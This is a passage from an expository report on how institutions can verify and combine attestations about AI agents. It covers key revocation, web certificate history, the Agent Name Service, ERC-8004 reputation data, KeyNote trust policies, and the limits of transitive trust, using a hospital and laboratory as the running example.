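The overlap procedure doesn't help if someone has stolen the old key. Participants learn of the new key from a configuration signed with the old one, and a thief can sign such a configuration too. The owner therefore has to establish a new key without relying on the old one. The laboratory can do this by proving its identity to the association again, which can then issue a new statement, but if the national authority loses its key, all fifty institutions have to repeat the first acceptance.

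OpenID Federation has no standard revocation process. Hedberg and colleagues expect participants to recheck the chain often, although a federation may define its own process. Between checks, participants rely on expiry to limit how long they trust a chain, which expires as soon as any statement in it does.

One sample statement in the specification has a lifetime of 604,800 seconds, or seven days. Suppose the association issues such a statement about the laboratory on Monday at 09:00. At 09:05 it learns that someone has stolen the laboratory's key, and it issues a replacement statement. A hospital that already holds the first statement can go on accepting the stolen key until 09:00 the following Monday. If the owner takes *d* days to discover the theft and verifiers keep copies of statements for up to *c* days, the stolen key can work for up to *d* + *c* days, and keeping copies for less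 time reduces only *c*.

The hospital could fetch a fresh statement every day instead of waiting for the old one to expire. But a sender can also enclose a chain with its message, and the thief would enclose Monday's chain. If the hospital accepts enclosed chains without fetching its own, it remains exposed to the thief until the old statement expires.

Short lifetimes add little network traffic. If each of the fifty institutions fetched one statement about each of the other 49 every hour, they would make 58,800 requests a day, a small load for an ordinary server. The main drawback of short lifetimes is that they make outages more disruptive. If statements last one hour and the association's server fails for three, its ten members drop out of the federation until it returns. A one-day lifetime would probably suit routine blood counts better, with a fresh check before anything that is hard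 to undo.

Whether statements signed before the change can still be trusted depends on why the key was withdrawn. If the owner replaced it routinely, older signatures are as trustworthy as before. OpenID Federation lets participants publish a signed list of their former keys, with dates and reasons for revocation, so that an inspector can still verify last year's chain. If the key was stolen, the date in a statement doesn't prove when it was signed, because the thief can write any date. The hospital needs separate evidence that the statement existed before the theft, such as its own timestamped copy or an entry in a log outside the thief's control.

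The owner can also backdate the revocation to the time of the theft. If the accreditation body discovers in June that someone copied its key in March, it would have to reissue everything it has signed since March.

### What happened on the web

Hedberg and colleagues avoid web certificates for their signing keys. They argue that systems differ in which certificate authorities they trust, and that attackers have compromised certificates that browsers trusted. A certificate authority is a company or public body that confirms which public key belongs to which website. Browsers accept many of these authorities as trust anchors, and most of the authorities can vouch for any site.

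In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued at least 531 false certificates. Someone used one of them, which covered Google's sites, to intercept traffic, mostly from Iran. The security firm Fox-IT counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered this certificate. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion that month and revoked the false certificates it had found, but it missed this one and made no public announcement.

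The attack came to light in late August, after a user in Iran reported a warning from the Chrome browser. Google had pinned the keys for its own sites inside Chrome, so the browser rejected a certificate that was otherwise valid. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government also used DigiNotar's certificates and had to replace them in a hurry. A federation that removes a compromised registry would face the same problem, because honest members depend on that registry too.

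Pinning had worked well for Google, and in 2015 a new internet standard, HTTP Public Key Pinning, made it available to every website. A site could tell a visitor's browser which keys to accept for a set period, often weeks or months. If the site lost those keys, returning visitors couldn't reach it until the period ended. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also pin their own key, so that visitors' browsers would reject the owner's. Few sites adopted the standard, and Chrome removed support in 2019, followed by Firefox in 2020.

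This counts less against pinning between institutions, because the hospital and the laboratory have a contract and can phone each other to correct a pin, while a website has no way to correct one in a stranger's browser. It is still a good reason not to let an incoming message create or change a pin.

Certificate Transparency, first published as a standard in 2013, makes false certificates visible. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, which accept new entries but no deletions. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. Chrome has required these promises for new certificates since 2018. A website's owner can watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

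But the logs also accept false certificates. An attacker who controls a certificate authority can still obtain a working certificate and use it until someone notices and browsers receive the revocation. If nobody monitors the log for the owner, the false certificate may go unnoticed until it expires.

All the major browsers now require logging, and certificate lifetimes are falling. The CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, voted in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and is due to reach 47 in March 2029. One reason for the cuts is that revocation has never worked reliably on the web. Browsers have often accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the service that reports its status. Some browser makers now send their users compact lists of revoked certificates. The web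 now relies on short lifetimes, much as OpenID Federation does.

### The Agent Name Service

The *Agent Name Service (ANS)* began as a proposal for a directory of agents with names similar to web addresses, which *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) outlined. The current design borrows heavily from the web. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, tie every agent to an internet domain. Anyone who controls a domain can apply, and an automated test confirms that control. According to GoDaddy's *ANS Developer Documentation*, enrolment at that company, which sells domain names, runs as follows:

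1. The applicant submits the agent's details and its certificate requests.
2. GoDaddy checks that the applicant controls the domain.
3. The applicant receives two certificates. In the design by Courtney and colleagues, an ordinary certificate authority issues one for the server, and a private one issues the other for the agent's identity.
4. GoDaddy or the applicant adds records to the domain's entry in the internet's naming system.
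5. The registration enters a transparency log, and the agent becomes active.

The identity certificate contains a name with a version number, such as "ans://v1.0.0.myagent.example.com". Each new version therefore needs a new certificate, and the log retains the history. But the operator supplies the version number, and the certificate doesn't prove that the server is currently running that version.

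The draft filed with the IETF gives clients three levels of checking. Bronze relies on certificates alone. Silver also compares the certificate with a record in the domain's DNS entry, using a standard called DANE. An attacker who has only deceived a certificate authority would fail that comparison. Gold also checks that the registration appears in the transparency log. Like the web's certificate logs, on which it is modeled, this log can expose a false registration but doesn't stop the registrar from making one.

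The registry confirms only that the applicant controlled a domain, and links that domain to a key and a version. An impostor can register a similar-looking domain and correctly enrol an agent there, so the hospital still has to know the laboratory's real domain. *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the home page of the Agent Name Service (ANS), states: "ANS establishes identity. Applications still decide what a peer may do." The specifications are still drafts, although working software exists. The home page gives no figures for actual use, such as the number of registered agents or completed checks.

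### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a system with no registration authority. It was designed for Ethereum, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain jointly and anyone can write to for a fee. The system went live there in January 2026 and on two compatible ledgers, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. It has an identity registry, a reputation registry for ratings by clients, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

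In the registry described by Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, anyone with an account can register an agent and receive a number for it, linked to a file that describes the agent and its services. *ERC-8004* says the registry ensures that the file belongs to the registered agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The 2025 draft also left users to check that the domain in a registration matched the agent's own card.

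Owners can sell these registrations. The ratings are attached to the agent's number, so a buyer also acquires the agent's reputation. A hospital that relied on agent 22 last month should check the ledger for a change of owner before relying on it again.

For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three ledgers up to 13 May 2026.

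| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Never given a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file with at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

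Of 173,473 registrations, only around 12,000, or 7 per cent, had a valid file that declared a service. Xiong and colleagues required an exact match in one field, so some of the rest may be working agents with badly formatted files. But a declared service may have no users. Bulk registration explains part of the excess. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 of the 32,343 agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a second study, by Mafrur and Khusumanegara, also found many registrations with little activity.

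The ratings are worse. Earlier versions of the standard required the agent to authorise a client before that client could rate it. The current version lets anyone except the agent's owner and operators rate it, even if they have never dealt with it. The median cost of a rating was between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

The rating can also be almost any number, and the registry's summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one more rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. Extreme values can also be legitimate, because the standard allows the same field to hold ratings, response times and revenue in dollars.

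The designers never intended anyone to rely on the plain average alone. Callers of the summary function have to say which reviewers to count, and Ethereum's text warns that fake accounts could manipulate unfiltered results. The designers expect others to build systems that rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found none in place. Until one exists, the hospital could count only reviewers it already knows, which amounts to pinning them.

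The validation registry is the closest of the three to the accreditation body's attestation. An agent's owner asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator records a score from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the three main ledgers by May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left this registry out because it held too little to study. Under Ethereum's text, the agent's owner chooses the validator, so the laboratory could pick a lenient one or set one up itself. The hospital would again have to decide which validators' keys to accept.

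## How are several attestations combined into one decision?

Once the hospital has pinned the right keys, it can tell who signed each attestation, but it still has to decide what each signature is evidence for. Even if the security auditor's key is genuine, for example, that is no reason to accept the auditor's opinion on blood counts.

### Trusting a key for particular actions

In *Decentralized Trust Management* (1996), Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy named this the trust management problem and described PolicyMaker, a system for handling it. They objected that a certificate shows who holds a key, while a program that receives a request must decide whether to trust the key for that purpose. To decide, the program had to extract the signer's name and look it up in a separate list of permissions. Every application had its own list, and a mistake in it could be as dangerous as a false certificate.

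PolicyMaker cuts out the name. A rule ties a key directly to certain actions, such as signing purchase orders for up to $500 alone, or for up to $5,000 with a second authorised signature. The system takes three inputs:

- The local policy, which holds the verifier's own rules. Nobody signs these, because the verifier accepts whatever it wrote itself.
- Credentials, which are signed statements from other parties, in the same form as the policy.
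- The requested action, with the keys of whoever requests it.

The software then looks for a path from the local policy to the requesting keys, with every condition along it satisfied. In one of the paper's examples, a company requires three directors to sign any purchase order of up to $1,000,000. In its policy, the company trusts a security office to write such rules, and the personnel office certifies the four directors' keys. The software accepts an $800,000 order signed by three of these directors.

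Two institutions can reach opposite decisions on the same credentials, as Blaze and his colleagues intended. They thought a single worldwide hierarchy of authorities would force competitors to trust parties they had no reason to trust.

PolicyMaker's successor, KeyNote, uses one small language for both policies and credentials. A program called the compliance checker makes the decision (Blaze, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1999, *The KeyNote Trust-Management System Version 2*). Every decision starts from a party named POLICY, which stands for the verifier itself and may authorise anything.

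### The hospital's policy in KeyNote

With short names in place of the keys, the hospital could write:

```
Authorizer: "POLICY"
Licensees: accreditation_key
Conditions: claim == "competence" && test == "blood count";

Authorizer: "POLICY"
Licensees: auditor_key
Conditions: claim == "data handling";

Authorizer: "POLICY"
Licensees: laboratory_key
Conditions: claim == "authority" && test == "blood count";
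```

The accreditation body's attestation then becomes a credential:

```
Authorizer: accreditation_key
Licensees: agent_key
Conditions: claim == "competence" && test == "blood count"
            && patient == "adult" && date < "20270901";
Signature: ...
```

Before sending tonight's count, the hospital's software queries the compliance checker three times, once for each claim, with the agent's key as the requester. For competence, the policy trusts the accreditation body, the accreditation body trusts the agent, and all the conditions hold, so the answer is yes. A competence credential signed by the auditor would have no effect, because the policy accepts the auditor's key only for data handling. The hospital sends the count if all three answers are yes.

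If the hospital dropped the claim field and asked only once, any one of the three attesters could approve the agent alone, because KeyNote takes the most favourable result when several of the verifier's own rules apply to a request. To require all three in a single query, the hospital would have to join their keys with "and" in one rule.

The hospital's software also has to describe the request accurately. KeyNote doesn't check the description, and it treats a missing number as zero. A rule that approves work costing less than $200 would therefore approve a request with no price, unless it also required a price above zero. The spending rules that Blaze and colleagues give as examples also lack this requirement.

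### Five ways to combine

| Rule | What the verifier allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-of | The action, if every required attestation passes | Competence, data handling and authority |
| Any-of | The action, if at least one passes | A certificate from either of two accreditation bodies |
| *k*-of-*n* | The action, if at least *k* of *n* pass | Approval by two of three accreditation bodies |
| Intersection | Only what every attestation permits | Adult counts from anywhere, and any counts from named hospitals, give adult counts from named hospitals |
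| Lowest level | The weakest grade that any attestation supports | "Approve" and "approve with human review" give "approve with human review" |

All-of and any-of are special cases of *k*-of-*n*, with *k* equal to *n* and one respectively. KeyNote handles grades as well as yes-or-no answers. It takes the lowest grade for "and", the highest for "or", and the *k*-th highest for *k*-of-*n*. If three accreditation bodies answer "refuse", "review" and "approve", a two-of-three rule gives "review".

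Intersection also applies to validity periods, so the hospital can rely on its three attestations together only until the first one expires, which is after thirty days at most.

The right rule depends on whether the attesters answer the same question. The hospital's three attesters answer different questions, so an all-of rule is the only sensible choice. Under a two-of-three rule, an accredited agent with a clean audit could receive blood counts even though the laboratory had never authorised it.

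But requiring all three doesn't make any one of them more accurate. If the accreditation body passes 5 per cent of the incompetent agents it tests, the hospital's exposure to incompetent agents stays at 5 per cent, because neither the audit nor the authorisation is about competence. To reduce it, the hospital needs more than one opinion on competence.

### What each rule costs

Suppose that three accreditation bodies test the same agent. Each wrongly approves a bad agent 5 per cent of the time and wrongly refuses a good one 10 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. (The figures are invented.)

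Under all-of, a bad agent gets through only if all three err, which has probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125. A good agent gets through only if none of them errs, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. Under two-of-three, a bad agent gets through if exactly two err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do, so the probability is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

| Rule | Bad agents approved | Good agents refused |
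|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0125% | 27.1% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 14.3% | 0.1% |

Two-of-three does better than a single accreditation body on both counts. All-of is much stricter, but it turns away more than a quarter of the good agents.

Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on how many bad agents apply and how much harm they do. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidates are bad. Moving from two-of-three to all-of would keep out about seven more bad agents and turn away about 2,190 more good ones. The stricter rule is better only if accepting a bad agent is at least 300 times as harmful as refusing a good one. That might be true for an agent that screens for leukaemia with no doctor rereading the counts, but it probably isn't for routine counts that a doctor will read anyway.

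### When attesters make the same mistake

The multiplication is valid only if the mistakes are independent, and attesters may share sources of error without realising it. All three bodies might use the same published test, and its answer key might be wrong. They might score the agent's answers with the same language model, or rely on sample results that the laboratory supplied. They may also all depend on the laboratory for their fees.

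Now add a 2 per cent chance that a bad agent meets a fault in the shared test that makes all three approve it. In the other 98 per cent of cases the bodies err independently, as before. Under all-of, the chance that a bad agent gets through becomes:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.000125 = 0.0201, or about 2.01 per cent

That is about 160 times the earlier figure of 0.0125 per cent. The figure for the two-of-three rule rises from 0.725 to 2.71 per cent, and the figure for the any-of rule rises from 14.3 to 16.0 per cent.

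The shared fault raises the rate even if each body is as accurate as before. If each body's 5 per cent error rate already includes it, all-of still lets through 2.00 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault.

Adding more bodies that use the same faulty test doesn't help. With six, the all-of rule would still approve 2 per cent of bad agents, and the share of good agents it refused would rise from 27.1 to 46.9 per cent. The hospital would do better with two bodies that use different tests. Even if each test had a separate 2 per cent chance of a fault, the two bodies together would approve about 0.48 per cent of bad agents and refuse 19 per cent of good ones. Both rates are lower than with three bodies that share one test.

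So before the hospital counts attesters, it should ask what test, data and software each one used. It can't learn this from an attestation that gives only a verdict, which is a good reason to require assessors to name their method in the signed text.

A rule that requires attestations from two of three bodies is meant to force a thief to steal two keys. If all three bodies keep their keys with the same cloud provider, one break-in could be enough to steal both.

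PGP, an email encryption program, had an early rule for combining attestations. Blaze and colleagues describe how a user could mark some people as fully trusted to confirm other people's keys and others as marginally trusted, and then count two marginal confirmations as one full confirmation. But if both marginally trusted people had copied the key from the same web page, the user had only one independent confirmation.

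### Warnings and withdrawals

On Tuesday the auditor discovers that configuration 4.2 can send patient data outside the laboratory after all. It wants to sign a statement telling hospitals to stop relying on the audit, but KeyNote has no way to express one. A KeyNote credential can add a reason to approve a request but never a reason to refuse it, so the ninety-day attestation continues to pass whatever else the auditor signs.

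Blaze and colleagues designed KeyNote this way and call the property monotonicity. If the network loses a credential, the verifier can at worst refuse a legitimate request. Monotonicity also suits a system in which agents present their own attestations, because an agent has a reason to withhold a warning about itself but not a credential that can only help it.

PolicyMaker handles revocation by withholding an approval instead of issuing a warning. An issuer can require two signatures, its own and one from a revocation service, which regularly publishes short-lived statements covering only keys that have not been revoked. Blaze and colleagues suggest that higher-value transactions could require more recent statements.

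The hospital's data-handling rule would then name both the auditor's key and the service's key, and accept a statement of good standing only if it is less than an hour old. On Tuesday the auditor notifies the service, which stops issuing statements for configuration 4.2. Within the hour, the hospital's software refuses the agent. The agent can't avoid this by withholding anything, because it needs a fresh statement and can no longer get one. But if the service breaks down, the hospital's software refuses every agent that depends on the service.

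Only parties that the policy names can stop an agent in this way. If another hospital in the federation sees the agent misread a count, that hospital's warning has no effect unless the policy also requires an attestation of good standing from a service that collects such reports. That service could block any agent, so the hospital using the policy has to trust it too.

The hospital's software could also look up warnings itself and include the answer in its description of the request. If the lookup fails, the result depends on how the rule is worded, because KeyNote treats a missing text field as empty. The condition `warning != "yes"` is then true and the request can pass, while `standing == "good"` is false and the software refuses.

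Some systems let a refusal override an approval. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026), an architecture decision record dated 29 May, proposes this for the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for controlling what agents may do. Microsoft (2026) released the toolkit in April. Under the proposal, institutions would install packages of policy rules signed by outside publishers. The software would combine the refusals from all the packages before considering any approval, and no package could remove or narrow another's refusal.

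The institution chooses the packages and pins the full set in advance, so an agent asking for access can't leave one out. But a careless or hostile publisher could stop work by refusing everything. The proposal therefore lets each institution decide which publishers may add refusals, and its sample settings don't allow a community publisher to do so. Microsoft keeps this separate from decisions about live requests between institutions, so installing a partner's rules doesn't mean accepting the partner's agents.

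### A fixed test with four conditions

KeyNote lets each verifier write any rule. McCann (2026), in *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, proposes a fixed test in which each institution fills in only the lists. McCann works at Mashin, the company whose software the paper describes.

The attestation is about an executor, a small program that carries out one step of an agent's workflow. A certified executor can only return a description of a requested action, which a separate program checks before acting on it. The executor can't open a network connection or write a file itself. A certifier confirms that the executor uses only functions from an approved list, then signs the result. The system that runs the executor then signs a record containing the certificate and a description of itself.

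Institution A accepts a record from institution B only if all four conditions hold:

1. A has accepted this list of approved functions, which it identifies by its hash.
2. A trusts the software that ran the executor.
3. A trusts the certifier.
4. The version of the list is at least the minimum that A requires.

This is an all-of rule, which is quick to apply and easy to audit. A can set its lists without negotiating with B. The fourth condition also serves as a crude form of revocation. If A raises its minimum from version 3 to version 4, it rejects every certificate made under version 3, including the sound ones. McCann has no mechanism for withdrawing a single certificate and leaves that to future work.

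McCann claims that a verifier gets cryptographic assurance without having to trust the certifier or the running system individually. That seems too strong, since two of the four conditions are lists of exactly these parties. The full check includes reading the executor to confirm which functions it uses, which could expose a dishonest certifier. But the record doesn't contain the executor, so the hospital has to trust the certifier unless it gets a copy some other way.

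B's evidence also arrives only after B has acted, so McCann doesn't prove that two institutions, each with complete controls, are still fully controlled when they work together. The hospital would receive the record along with the laboratory's interpretation. It could reject the interpretation, but it would already have sent the blood count.

The paper's measurements cover the speed, size and repeatability of four executors on one type of computer, but not an exchange between institutions. The test also doesn't measure competence.

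### When two policies apply to the same request

So far only the hospital's policy has applied, but the laboratory also has rules about what its agent may accept, and a request has to satisfy both policies. Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), another proposal for the Agent Governance Toolkit, takes the intersection of the two, so an agent may use another institution's tool only if its own institution and the tool's institution both allow it.

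The proposal, ADR 0008, is dated 24 April 2026. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the project's index, uses "accepted" to mean implemented. In June 2026 it still listed ADR 0008 as proposed, along with ADR 0007, the identity scheme that ADR 0008 depends on. The rule is therefore a design, and Microsoft gives no measurements for it.

In the hospital's case, the agent's side is the hospital and the tool's side is the laboratory. The hospital's agent sends its identity token and, optionally, a signed statement of the hospital's limits, such as permitted purposes and the countries where the data may go. The laboratory's software compares these limits with the laboratory's policy and decides, so the laboratory doesn't have to disclose that policy.

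Each limit needs its own kind of comparison. If the hospital permits clinical use and the laboratory accepts clinical and research requests, the request can proceed for clinical use, which both allow. For countries, a partial overlap isn't enough, because every country the laboratory uses has to be on the hospital's list. If the hospital permits processing in Ireland and Germany, and the laboratory uses servers in Germany and the United States, the hospital should refuse, because the data might go to the United States. The proposal allows the hospital's side to make this check before it sends anything. That seems essential, because otherwise the hospital depends on the laboratory to enforce the hospital's own limits.

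#### Conflicts

A refusal comes with a code for one of four reasons: the agent's side forbids the request, the tool's side forbids it, the two policies conflict, or the software couldn't evaluate a policy. Policies conflict when each could be satisfied alone but not both together. For example, the hospital might require the laboratory to delete results within a day, while the laboratory's rules require it to keep them for thirty days.

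The refusal may include a short message, which must not reveal the rules behind the refusal. It also carries an identifier that staff on both sides can find in their logs and use to sort out the conflict by phone or email. Microsoft concedes that refusals may be hard to understand and that operators will still have to contact each other directly to debug them.

#### Changes of policy

The laboratory publishes a numbered version of its policy details, and the hospital's agent keeps a copy for five minutes by default. The effect of a change depends on its direction. Suppose the agent fetches version 8 at 21:00.

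- If the laboratory tightens its policy at 21:01, it publishes version 9 and makes 9 the minimum. The agent's next request fails because its copy is out of date, and it has to fetch version 9 before trying again.
- If the laboratory loosens its policy at 21:01, it leaves the minimum alone. The agent may go on using version 8 until 21:05, and at worst it misses four minutes of new permissions.

A request already in progress can finish under the policy in force when it began. If it is still running after that policy expires, the laboratory may stop it and require a new check.

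This asymmetry is sensible, but someone has to decide which changes count as tightening. If version 9 permits one new test and bans another, the laboratory should treat the change as tightening. Otherwise, agents could keep requesting the banned test for up to five minutes.

The scheme also protects the laboratory better than the hospital. The hospital's signed limits, like the agent's identity token, stay valid for fifteen minutes. If the hospital tightens its limits at 21:01, a faulty agent could still present the old ones until about 21:15. Statements that expire sooner would shorten that period.

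Intersection protects each institution from the other's looser rules, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the agent. If both policies rely on the same accreditation body and that body is wrong, the request will satisfy both policies. The proposal also doesn't extend trust along chains of three or more institutions by default.

### When someone else does the combining

An institution may not have the knowledge to check every part of a system itself. A server can contain processors from several suppliers, each with its own method of checking and its own confidential reference data. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several checking services can share the work for such machines. It is an IETF draft from May 2026, not a standard. Its "verifiers" are closer to the hospital's attesters.

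In one arrangement, a lead service receives the machine's evidence, splits it up and sends each part to a specialized service. It collects the signed partial results, may apply its own policy, and passes a combined result to the institution that has to decide. In the other, the services work in sequence. Each one checks the part it can verify and forwards the evidence with the results so far.

The lead service is a single point of failure. An attacker who controls it can report a pass when a specialist reported a failure. When services are arranged in a sequence, any compromised service can insert false results or drop evidence. If each of five services had an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised, there would be a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one was compromised.

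Deshpande and colleagues recommend that each service in a sequence sign its own results, so that everyone after it can detect tampering. The hospital should ask for those signed results along with the combined verdict. With them, it can apply its own composition policy instead of relying on someone else's, and see which parts nobody checked.

A single verdict can also hide how the attesters reached it. Sample code published by Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the site for proposed Ethereum standards, shows how a program could write verdicts about agents' actions to the ERC-8004 validation registry. The comments in the code distinguish four sources for a verdict:

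- The agent's own side vouches for the action.
- An independent mediator judges it.
- A mathematical proof shows that the action satisfies a policy that stays secret.
- The check is public, and anyone can repeat it.

According to the comments, these different guarantees get "silently conflated into a single green checkmark" without a label. The code therefore adds a field for the method, along with a hash of the exact action the verdict covers.

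McCann takes a similar precaution. His system also runs executors that have passed only a weaker analysis, or none, and it records which of the three levels applied to each run. An institution can set a minimum level for each workflow.

Averaging numerical scores loses even more information. Suppose the hospital scores each attestation from 0 to 100 and accepts any agent with an average of at least 60. An agent scores 100 for competence, 100 for data handling and 0 for authority, because the laboratory has withdrawn its permission. It passes with an average of 67, whereas the lowest-level rule would give it 0.

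## Can trust be passed from one institution to another?

When a blood count suggests leukaemia, the laboratory's agent sends it to an agent at a specialist centre. The hospital has pinned the laboratory's key and checked its agent's accreditation, but it has never dealt with the centre. Under direct trust, the hospital would accept the centre's reading only if it came with attestations from attesters that the hospital itself has accepted for that kind of claim. Under transitive trust, it would accept the reading because the laboratory vouches for the centre.

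### Doing the work, judging it and choosing the judges

"Trust" can mean three kinds of reliance here, and each calls for different evidence.

| The hospital relies on | To do what | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | Read adult blood counts | Its past readings turned out to be right |
| The accreditation body | Say which agents can read blood counts | The agents it approved do well in practice |
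| The accreditation body, as an introducer | Say which other accreditation bodies test properly | It has examined how those bodies test |

A laboratory can read blood counts very well but still judge other agents poorly. To judge an agent, it would need a set of difficult counts with known answers, large enough to reveal rare mistakes. It would also need to have no financial interest in the result, yet it may have picked the specialist centre because the centre was cheap. Similarly, an accreditation body that tests agents carefully may never have examined how a foreign accreditation body works.

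Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, make the same distinction with a doctor. You may trust her completely with your health, but if she recommends a mechanic, her medical skill tells you nothing about the mechanic. The inference is more plausible when both people do the same job, since someone skilled at a task is often a fair judge of others who do it, though not always. On their account, the hospital can take over the laboratory's trust in the centre if it believes three things:

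- The laboratory trusts the centre for this task, and not just for some other task.
- The laboratory's skill at the task also makes it a competent judge of others.
- The laboratory's idea of "good enough" is acceptable to the hospital.

The last condition is easy to overlook. The laboratory may accept a centre that is right 95 times in 100, because one of its own doctors rereads every report. A hospital that would start treatment based on the report might want one that is right 99 times in 100.

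A laboratory that judges the centre's competence correctly may still be wrong about how the centre will treat a hospital. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish ability from willingness, and willingness often depends on who is asking. If the laboratory is the centre's largest customer, it may get its results within the hour, while a hospital that sends ten counts a year waits days. The laboratory's good experience carries over to the hospital only if the centre has the same reasons to serve both well, for instance because it charges everyone the same price for the same service.

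*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an example in which Bob recommends his garage to Alice because Carol has always serviced his car well. Carol does so because she hopes Bob will ask her out. Bob's trust in Carol is justified and his recommendation is honest, but Alice gets worse service than he does.

### When someone else adds to the list

In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) objected to one party being able to add to another's trust assumptions without the other's explicit consent, and sometimes without its knowledge. They called this "unintensional transitivity", and Christianson later called it promiscuous transitivity.

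Suppose the hospital once caught the specialist centre altering results and decided never to use it again. If trust passes automatically, the laboratory can undo that decision by signing a contract with the centre. The hospital would then depend on a centre it believes is dishonest, and if the laboratory keeps its subcontractors secret for commercial reasons, the hospital would find out only after something had gone wrong. The harm is that the hospital loses control over its own risks, even if the centre has since reformed.

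Key hierarchies have the same weakness. In Christianson's example, a client wants the public key of someone enrolled in a different branch of the tree. Neither the client's own authority nor the root knows that key, so the client has to assume that the root is right to trust the authority in the other branch. Anyone may need a key from any branch, so every client has to trust the whole tree. *A non-transitive trust model for key distribution* (Herald, Clarke and Christianson, 2010) argues that PGP makes the same hidden assumption, and proposes a model in which trust is subjective to each user and doesn't pass from one party to another. The path and name limits in OpenID Federation reduce this exposure if the authority sets them.

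#### A proof that fails

Christianson also examines a tempting proof that trust must be transitive. He defines trust as a rule of inference: A trusts B about a statement if A comes to believe the statement on believing that B made it. Applied to the hospital, the proof goes like this:

1. The hospital considers the laboratory competent, so it would believe whatever the laboratory believes about blood counts.
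2. The laboratory trusts the centre about blood counts.
3. The hospital receives a report from the centre.
4. If the laboratory had seen this report, it would have believed it.
5. So the hospital should believe it too.

Christianson points out that the proof must contain an error, because it never assumes that the laboratory is honest and would work just as well if the laboratory lied. The fourth step is faulty because the laboratory might have read the same words differently. For example, it may have agreed with the centre that "provisional" means that software produced the reading and no doctor has looked at it. The laboratory would then know to wait for the final report, but the hospital, unaware of this agreement, would take the provisional reading as a finding.

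In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a backup of Bob's cryptographic key and has to either publish or destroy it while Bob is offline. She gives Alice a message for Bob that appears to contain the key. Bob knows this message means Carol has destroyed the key. Alice believes something false, though Bob has told her nothing.

This refutes the claim that trust passes along automatically, but it doesn't show that an institution should never accept an introduction. Christianson says that nobody can do anything useful in a distributed system without some trust assumptions. He aims to confine them so that people can keep track of the risks they have taken on.

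He also separates trust from reliance, which does pass along a chain. If the hospital relies on the laboratory and the laboratory relies on the centre, the hospital relies on the centre even if it doesn't know this. But reliance needn't involve much risk if the hospital can check the result. A hospital whose own haematologist rechecks every suspected case of leukaemia depends far less on the centre's honesty than one that files the report without reading it.

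Christianson mentions another approach, called Trust* and developed with colleagues, in which parties underwrite one another. The laboratory might guarantee the centre's work to the hospital, pay if the work is wrong, and recover the money from the centre under a separate contract. The hospital then needs to trust only the laboratory, and only to pay. Payment would be a much better remedy for a wrong invoice than for a missed leukaemia.

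### Passing on authority within limits

People often pass trust along, and Josang and Pope, in *Semantic Constraints for Trust Transitivity*, set out principles for expressing and analysing such chains formally. Institutions need a way to allow this without losing control. The hospital could allow the laboratory to send suspected leukaemias, and nothing else, to one further institution, which may not send them on again. This delegation is limited in subject and depth, and it avoids Christianson and Harbison's objection because the hospital has agreed to it.

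*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a design for data sharing between institutions in which the data's owner limits which fields can be shared, what can be done with them, how many times they can be passed on, and for what purpose. Recipients may tighten these limits when they pass the data on, but may not loosen them. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know in advance how the laboratory will divide up its work. How strict the limits should be is an open question, because stricter limits protect the data better but allow less useful work.

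*AgentCap* (2026) shows how software can enforce such limits. An agent with a signed permission can give part of it to another agent by signing a new permission, and a request that would widen the authority is invalid from the start. A separate rule lists which types of agent may delegate to which, and how long the chain of delegations may be. The verifier works back from the last permission to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the authority has not widened, and that nobody has revoked the permission. It never relies on a stored result from an earlier check.

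Designs differ in how they check the narrowing of permissions. *InterSAGE* (2026) intersects the permissions at each step, so the verifier only has to compare sets and check signatures. It contrasts this with the Agent Identity Protocol, which attaches logical rules to each permission and needs a rule engine to evaluate them at every step. Rules can express more, such as a limit that depends on the time of day, but comparing sets is easier to implement correctly and to audit.

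All of this works for authority because one party can grant it to another. If the hospital lets the laboratory read adult counts, the laboratory can grant at most that much, and a program can verify that it granted no more. But the laboratory can't grant the centre any of its competence, so a chain of correctly narrowed permissions may still end at an agent that can't tell leukaemia from a viral infection. The hospital still needs an attestation about the centre's competence from someone able to judge it.

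### What direct trust costs

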